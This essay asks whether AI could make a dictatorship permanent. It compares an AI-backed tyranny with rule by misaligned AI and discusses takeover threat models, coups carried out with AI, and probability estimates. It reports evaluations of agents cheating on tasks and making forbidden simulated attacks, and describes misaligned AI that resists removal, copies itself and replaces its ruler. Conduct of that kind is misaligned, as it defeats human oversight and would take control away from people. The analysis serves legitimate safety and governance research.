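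Cheating on a smaller scale is common, but its frequency varies widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, but reached 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Even the lowest rate, 0.8% per task, would add up in a government. An agent would have about an even chance of cheating at least once in 87 tasks, and a state that gave its agents a million tasks a day would get 8,000 dishonest results a day. Few of these would threaten a ruler, because an agent can fake a maintenance report without plotting a coup. But a faked report on his missile defences could matter to him a great deal.

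Asking AI models about their own conduct is not a reliable way to check it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models cheated in cyber tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, and that when asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. The institute used an automated monitor to look for cheating, and warns that the monitor may have missed some cases.

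Newer models have not always behaved better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model made forbidden attacks in simulations more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The institute had turned off the safeguards that would normally block such attacks. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison. The two tests measured different things, so they do not show that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

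### Whether training for loyalty carries over

A ruler could test his AI systems on simulated coups and still not know what they would do in a real one. Lindsey (2026), who leads Anthropic's work on understanding what happens inside AI models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", meaning that what a model learns in training may not carry over to other situations. He also warns that monitoring what models write may catch fewer problems, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

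Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test reduced its misbehaviour on that test but not on separate audits. Training of this kind could leave a ruler worse off, since his systems would pass the loyalty test without being much more loyal. Training on documents about the principles a model should follow, and on stories of AI systems behaving admirably, generalised better. A dictator could presumably write his own principles and stories, although nobody has shown that devotion to one man would generalise as well as ordinary decency.

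So a ruler who handed his state to AI systems today would be taking a serious risk. The evidence is a much weaker guide to what will be possible in 20 years. Present models come from companies that compete to release capable products quickly, whereas *AGI and Lock-in* imagines an institution that gives up speed for reliability. The wide range of cheating rates also suggests that developers can improve behaviour considerably. But lowering the rate from 62.8% to 0.8% would not rule out a rare shared failure over 1,000 years, and no test lasting a few months could rule one out either.

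### Carrying out a dead ruler's instructions

In the past, a dead ruler's successors decided how far to follow his instructions. In the winter of 1922–23 Lenin dictated a letter urging his colleagues to remove Stalin as the party's general secretary. After Lenin died, they had the letter read to delegates at a party congress but did not publish it, and they kept Stalin in his post. In 1977 Hua Guofeng's leadership promised to uphold whatever decisions Mao had made. Deng and his allies countered with one of Mao's own slogans, "seek truth from facts", and abandoned much of what Mao had done.

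An AI executor that remained loyal would not bury an inconvenient letter, but it would still have to decide which of Mao's sayings applied. MacAskill suggests reloading the original AI system to settle such disputes, which he compares to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing either the ruler's own mind or an AI system that had questioned him at length about difficult cases.

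A ruler's views change over time, so someone must choose which version of them an AI system should preserve. Mao brought Deng back into government in 1973 and purged him again in April 1976. A copy of Mao made in 1974 would probably have trusted Deng, but one made in the summer of 1976 would not.

The stored mind would also know nothing of events after its creation, so whoever briefed it could influence its verdict, and would have some of the power that Sejanus had over Tiberius. Suppose a ruler forbids foreigners ever to own his country's farmland. A century after his death, most food comes from factories, and a foreign company wants to buy one of these factories. The stored mind may allow the purchase if the briefing describes it as the sale of a building, but will probably refuse if the briefing says foreigners are taking control of the nation's food.

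Finnveden and colleagues recognise that an incomplete summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible. They propose briefing many copies of the AI differently, letting them discuss how to brief further copies, and treating disagreement as a warning. If the copies still could not agree, the institution would choose an option that might not be the best but was clearly not disastrous. In the example, it would refuse the sale and lose some money.

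One lost sale would not matter, but unclear cases would multiply as the world became less like the one the ruler had known. An AI executor that refused to act in all of them would slowly bring the country to a standstill, and the country could survive that only if no rival was still advancing. The ruler could instead appoint living people to settle the unclear cases, but they could then reinterpret his words to justify different policies, as Deng did with Mao's.

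## Whether an AI-backed tyranny would be as permanent as rule by misaligned AI

If AI systems went on enforcing a dead ruler's wishes, his subjects might notice little difference between his rule and that of a misaligned AI that had seized power. Either way, machines would run the country, and nobody could vote them out or stop them by going on strike. Whether both kinds of rule would be equally permanent depends on what "permanent" means and on whether the machines would keep following the ruler's wishes.

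### What makes a catastrophe unrecoverable

A catastrophe is unrecoverable if it leaves people with almost no chance of regaining control of their future. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes three kinds of lasting disaster: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. Ord is concerned with how much value the future can still hold rather than who controls it. He might not call life under a permanent dictator who treated everyone well a dystopia, even though people would have lost control for good.

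How long a regime lasts is also separate from how bad it is. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people, but its rule ended after four years. A mild dictatorship that never ended would be far less cruel, but society could never recover from it.

Even a very long tyranny can be recoverable. The constant 0.07% yearly risk that gives a regime an even chance of lasting 1,000 years leaves it only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting 10,000. To have a real chance of lasting for ever, it must keep reducing its risk. If the yearly risk starts at *h* and halves every *T* years, the chance that the regime never ends is about

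exp(−1.44hT)

If a regime's annual risk of ending halves every century, a regime that starts at 0.1% has an 87% chance of never ending. One that starts at 1% has a 24% chance, and one that starts at 5%, the average for dictatorships since 1946, has less than a 0.1% chance.

The end of a tyranny doesn't always return control to the people. Another tyranny may follow, which delays recovery, or humanity may die out or lose control to AI, which rules recovery out. Let *r* be the yearly chance that people regain control, and *x* the yearly chance that something irreversible happens instead. The chance that people ever regain control is then

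r / (r + x)

If *r* is 1% and *x* is 2%, that chance is only one in three, even though the tyranny would last just 33 years on average. A short tyranny can therefore do permanent damage.

Permanence is harder to define when one person could end the tyranny but never will. Ord calls important features of the future locked in when they are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues object that this depends on whose abilities one counts, since a dictator could free everyone with a single order. They instead consider how predictable the long-term outcome has become. They also allow for institutions that are stable against everything except certain people's decisions, which is a good description of an AI-backed tyranny whose ruler is still alive.

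### Why rule by misaligned AI might never end

A misaligned AI that had gained control of the world would lack most of the weaknesses that ended past dictatorships. It would not age. If it ran its own factories, power stations and weapons, it would not need staff who could refuse its orders. It could keep copies in many places, so destroying one data centre would achieve little. It would also resist removal even if it did not hate people, because it couldn't achieve its goals once switched off.

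Misaligned AI might also kill everyone, leaving nobody to recover. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill says that if people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. After an AI takeover, however, he expects the AI to go on building its own civilisation, which would presumably leave no room for another species to build one.

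This argument assumes that the AI has already taken power and can stay united. An AI building a more capable successor would have its own alignment problem, because the successor might not share its aims. Copies with different jobs might develop different aims and fight. But the winner would probably be another AI, so AI rule could be quite unstable and people could still be unable to regain control.

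### The equivalence argument

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Rose Hadshar, gives the main reasons for thinking that an AI-backed tyranny would be just as hard to reverse. If machines did all the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would have no force. AI could preserve a ruler's values after his death, and a single global power would have no foreign enemies. Written out in full, the argument is:

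1. Rule by misaligned AI would be unrecoverable because the AI doesn't age, needs no human staff, can copy itself and resists removal.
2. A tyranny that relied on AI for force, administration and production would acquire the same traits.
3. A regime with those traits could not end in any other way that returned control to people.
4. An AI-backed tyranny would therefore be as unrecoverable as rule by misaligned AI.

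The conclusion follows if the other three statements are true. The claim about misaligned AI is plausible if the AI controls the whole world, but much less plausible if it controls only one country, since other states could attack it. A fair comparison must therefore assume that the tyrant and the AI control the same amount of territory.

The weakest claim is that a tyranny would acquire the AI's traits, because those traits belong to the machines and not to the ruler. He can still die of a stroke even if his AI police force can restore itself from a backup. He benefits from the machines' durability only while they obey him.

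A regime with those traits would probably also have other ways to end. A living ruler could give up power, fall out with his partners or make a disastrous mistake. These possibilities matter more when there are fewer other ways for the regime to end.

### Three stages of automation

A tyranny would probably acquire these traits in stages. At first, AI would assist human staff, as it does in China, where people still make the arrests. Later, machines might do most of the enforcement for a living ruler. Finally, AI systems might keep ruling after his death. The table shows which historical weaknesses would remain at each stage, assuming the AI works as intended.

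| Weakness | AI assists human staff | Machines enforce, ruler alive | AI rules after his death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler's death and succession | Remains | Remains | Gone |
| Betrayal by the elite | Reduced | Fewer plotters, but control of the machines is a single prize | Gone, unless people can still retrain the AI |
| Refusal by enforcers | Reduced | Mostly gone, except among engineers | Gone |
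| Hidden dissent | Reduced | Revolts can still start but rarely succeed | Revolts can still start but rarely succeed |
| Need for a productive population | Remains | Depends on how much work machines do | Gone |
| Foreign defeat or pressure | Remains | Remains, unless the regime dominates the world | Remains, unless the regime dominates the world |

While AI only assists human staff, the equivalence argument fails because every historical weakness of dictatorships survives to some degree. Once machines enforce the ruler's orders, ordinary people have very little power to remove him, but his colleagues and foreign enemies may still be able to.

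Coup plotters might not need to capture all of a state's AI systems. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson suggests that in a democracy 10% of them could be enough if the other 90% did nothing. Such a coup would probably put a new dictator in control of the same systems.

An AI-backed tyranny is most like rule by misaligned AI after the ruler dies, if his regime dominates the world. By then nobody can soften his rule, and his AI systems have all the traits that would make a misaligned AI hard to remove.

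A tyranny could collapse before it got that far, so the speed of AI progress matters. Suppose its yearly risk of collapse is 3% while AI assists human staff and 1.5% once machines enforce the ruler's orders. The regime would have a 41% chance of surviving both periods if each lasted 20 years, and an 87% chance if each lasted three. Rapid progress would give opponents much less time to act while the regime still depended on people.

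### How the outcome depends on alignment

A tyrant can use AI to make his rule last only if the AI reliably serves him. Finnveden and colleagues think that if nobody learns to align advanced AI, and people keep building more systems and making them more capable, humans will probably end up ruled by misaligned AI.

Davidson told AXRP that a coup could succeed even if the alignment problem was unsolved, because a leader might wrongly believe his AI was loyal. The leader would give it control of a robot army and seize power, and the AI would later replace him. A leader who knew his AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it an army.

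| | The AI is loyal | The AI is secretly misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler trusts it with force | A tyranny that might last indefinitely | The AI can replace the ruler |
| Ruler doesn't trust it | Human enforcers, with the old weaknesses | Human enforcers, with the old weaknesses |

If the ruler trusts the AI with the use of force, ordinary people probably lose control whether or not the AI is loyal. A loyal AI would make the tyranny as durable as the machines, while a disloyal one would take the ruler's place. The equivalence argument is therefore nearly right about a ruler who hands everything over, though not for the reason it gives.

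Distrust of AI can prevent both outcomes, at least for a while. 80,000 Hours notes that fear of misalignment might make power-seekers less willing to use AI in a coup, because the AI might turn on them. Davidson doubts that alignment research adds much to the danger of coups, unless everyone learns that alignment has been solved. That exception could matter because a cautious dictator waiting for proof of the AI's loyalty would then have it. However, a ruler who feared his own generals or defeat in a war might not wait.

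### Partly reliable AI

Real AI systems may be neither perfectly loyal nor bent on taking over. Stiennon (2026), a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, argues that the methods for aligning AI with the people it serves don't always work. He expects that developers probably won't fix these problems before AI becomes far more powerful.

The effect of a partly reliable AI on a tyranny depends on how the AI fails. Scattered failures, such as faked maintenance reports or missed alerts, would make the regime less effective and could give its opponents an opening. If most copies of the AI shared a flaw that turned them against the ruler at the same moment, the AI could take over before anyone could react.

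There is therefore a middle case, in which the AI is good enough to support a tyranny but not to make it permanent. It may not last long, because the ruler has a strong reason to make his systems more reliable. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that people regain control, a 1% chance that the AI takes over and a 3% chance that the ruler's engineers make the AI dependable enough to make his rule permanent. The middle case would then last about 17 years on average, with a one-in-three chance of ending in people regaining control.

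A ruler could deliberately stay in the middle case by keeping people in charge of his most important weapons and data centres. He would give up some protection against his own officers in return for protection against his machines.

### A ruler who relents, quarrels or blunders

Dictators occasionally relax their own control. In Taiwan, Chiang Ching-kuo chose not to suppress a new opposition party in 1986, and the next year he ended 38 years of martial law. Taiwan became a democracy over the decade after his death in January 1988. But a growing opposition at home and the United States had both been pressuring him, and AI might free a future dictator from both pressures.

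An ageless ruler would have a very long time to change his mind. If he had a 0.1% chance of relenting each year, he would have a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years. MacAskill agrees that a world dictator might later cede power or reconsider his values, but thinks serious reflection is less likely under a dictatorship because nobody could make the dictator defend his opinions or even listen to opposing ones.

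Technology might remove this possibility too. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences, most easily if their minds run on computers. A fanatic could then make himself permanently certain of his ideology. Few past tyrants would have seen any need for this, but a ruler who expected to live for centuries might well worry about how he would change.

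A misaligned AI's aims could also change, but a change would be less likely to help people. Most human rulers care about some other people and know what a decent life is like, so a modest change of heart could be enough for them to give people their freedom back. If an AI's goals had nothing to do with human welfare, they could change many times without the AI ever wanting to do that.

If several people share control of the AI systems, they could quarrel. Each might suspect the others of trying to take over, and in a dispute one faction might ask the public or a foreign state for help. A sole ruler would have no partners to quarrel with, but also nobody to stop him from making a catastrophic mistake, as Stalin did before the German invasion. MacAskill expects advanced AI to make such mistakes rarer by forecasting more accurately, at least for rulers who listen to it.

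A ruler could also lose control so gradually that they hardly noticed. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, asked in an interview with Robert Wiblin how kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. English landowners likewise had land and political connections, but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that even AI systems aligned with particular people or groups could lead civilisation towards outcomes nobody wants, such as growth for its own sake.

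This is only partly encouraging for a tyrant's subjects. English kings lost their power to other people, mainly to Parliament, and over centuries most adults gained a share of it. An AI-backed tyrant might lose his power to the AI systems that ran his economy, which would leave his subjects no closer to governing themselves.

### Whether human or AI rule would be worse

People would probably be more likely to survive under a tyrant than under a misaligned AI, because most rulers want people to rule over. Their survival would keep recovery possible, but they would also be under the control of someone who might enjoy hurting them.

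In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson first compares the average AI with the average person. Developers can reward an AI for kindness and watch it much more closely than any society watches its children, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness in people. He therefore expects AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than people do.

Most people would never take over the world, and neither would a well-trained AI. An AI that did so would have shown that its training had failed in at least one respect, though Davidson thinks it might still have fairly good values. A person who did so would probably be unusually ruthless and self-obsessed, and might also be sadistic or vengeful. Davidson thinks an AI is less likely to have those motives, and less likely to make enormous, stupid mistakes.

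He also gives reasons why AI takeover could be worse than an AI-backed tyranny. A secure ruler has less to gain from cruelty than one who fears being overthrown. Future AI systems may also learn mostly from automated tasks that reward productivity, which could leave them with goals that are almost worthless to people. On balance, he leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad.

His description of current models as "really nice and ethical" looks too generous after the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that researchers often discussed the question at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and that various people concluded human takeover was probably better in expectation. Nobody has evidence about the values of an AI capable of taking over the world, so this disagreement is unlikely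 to be settled soon.

Davidson compares how bad each outcome would be, and he could be right even if human tyranny were easier to escape. A sadist might do more harm in a century of rule than an indifferent AI that mostly left people alone would do in 10,000 years.

### Doubts about lock-in

Some people doubt that anything short of extinction can determine the long-term future. They think the effects of today's events "wash out" over time, as the effects of most ancient kings' decisions have. MacAskill replies that past turmoil doesn't prove turmoil will continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while but always comes to rest.

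Finnveden and colleagues add that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it will eventually enter one. That reasoning is sound, but it requires such states to exist. Extinction is certainly one, but no government has ever come close to being permanent, and the argument that one could be depends on technology that nobody has built yet.

The speed of digital minds is another reason to doubt that a regime would last. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Finnveden and colleagues quote, imagines a society of digital minds that experience about 1,000 years in one calendar year. If the risk of political upheaval depended on experienced time, a regime with a 0.07% chance of falling in each experienced year would have only an even chance of surviving one calendar year.

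Finnveden and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from this example. Human leaders who wanted just to live out their natural lifetimes in such a world would have a strong reason to make it extremely stable. If they failed, it is hard to see how biological people would prevail, since they would experience the same upheavals about 1,000 times more slowly than the digital minds.

### Published probabilities

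The best-known estimates of lasting totalitarian rule are guesses, and they cover different events.

| Source | Event | Estimate | How reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Clare, for 80,000 Hours | Within about a century, a regime gains a decisive advantage and entrenches itself | 0.3%, reported as below 1% | Three guesses multiplied together |
| Bryan Caplan | A totalitarian world government emerges within 1,000 years and lasts at least another 1,000 | 5% | A single overall judgement |

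Spread evenly over the ten centuries, Caplan's 5% is about 0.5% per century, which is closer to Clare's 0.3% than it first looks. Neither figure comes from data, so their agreement is little evidence that either is right.

Someone impressed by recent AI progress might raise one factor in Clare's calculation for 80,000 Hours, the chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, from 25% to 80%. That would bring his overall estimate to 1%. The chance that a would-be permanent ruler succeeds matters most. Clare set it low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist, so it would be a mistake to treat the low estimate as a reason not to resist.

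Caplan's 5% estimate depends heavily on politics. With cheap genetic screening for personality, he would lower it to 3% if parents remained free to choose, but raise it to 10% if governments regulated the technology extensively. In Econlib (2008) he says that he has never lost a night's sleep over the danger, and that no sensible person worries about a one-in-a-million threat to his own life. By his own estimate the danger is much greater than that, since 5% spread evenly over 1,000 years is about a 1 in 250 chance that such a government emerges during an 80-year lifetime.

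Other writers rank the danger without giving it a probability. In the AXRP interview, Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups second in importance, after AI takeover, but first in where extra effort should go, because so few people work on them. He finds it easy to imagine the winners holding on to power for a very long time, though that doesn't show it is likely. Hadshar's profile places extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, while Clare's treats stable totalitarianism as somewhat less urgent. Hadshar's category is broader, because a few people could control the future without running a totalitarian state.

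MacAskill expects that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future could be, mostly through routes other than extinction or AI takeover. This is also a personal judgement, and it can't be converted into a probability of tyranny, because locking in a good constitution would reduce the variance too. Ord puts the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in ten, but gives no separate figure for dystopia. His estimate is about thirty times Clare's, which suggests that rule by misaligned AI is the much more likely of the two disasters, if either guess is roughly right.

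Caplan's figure is also a poor measure of whether people could ever recover, since a world government could meet his 1,000-year threshold and still fall later. Clare's estimate comes closer to measuring permanence because it covers only a regime that entrenches itself indefinitely.
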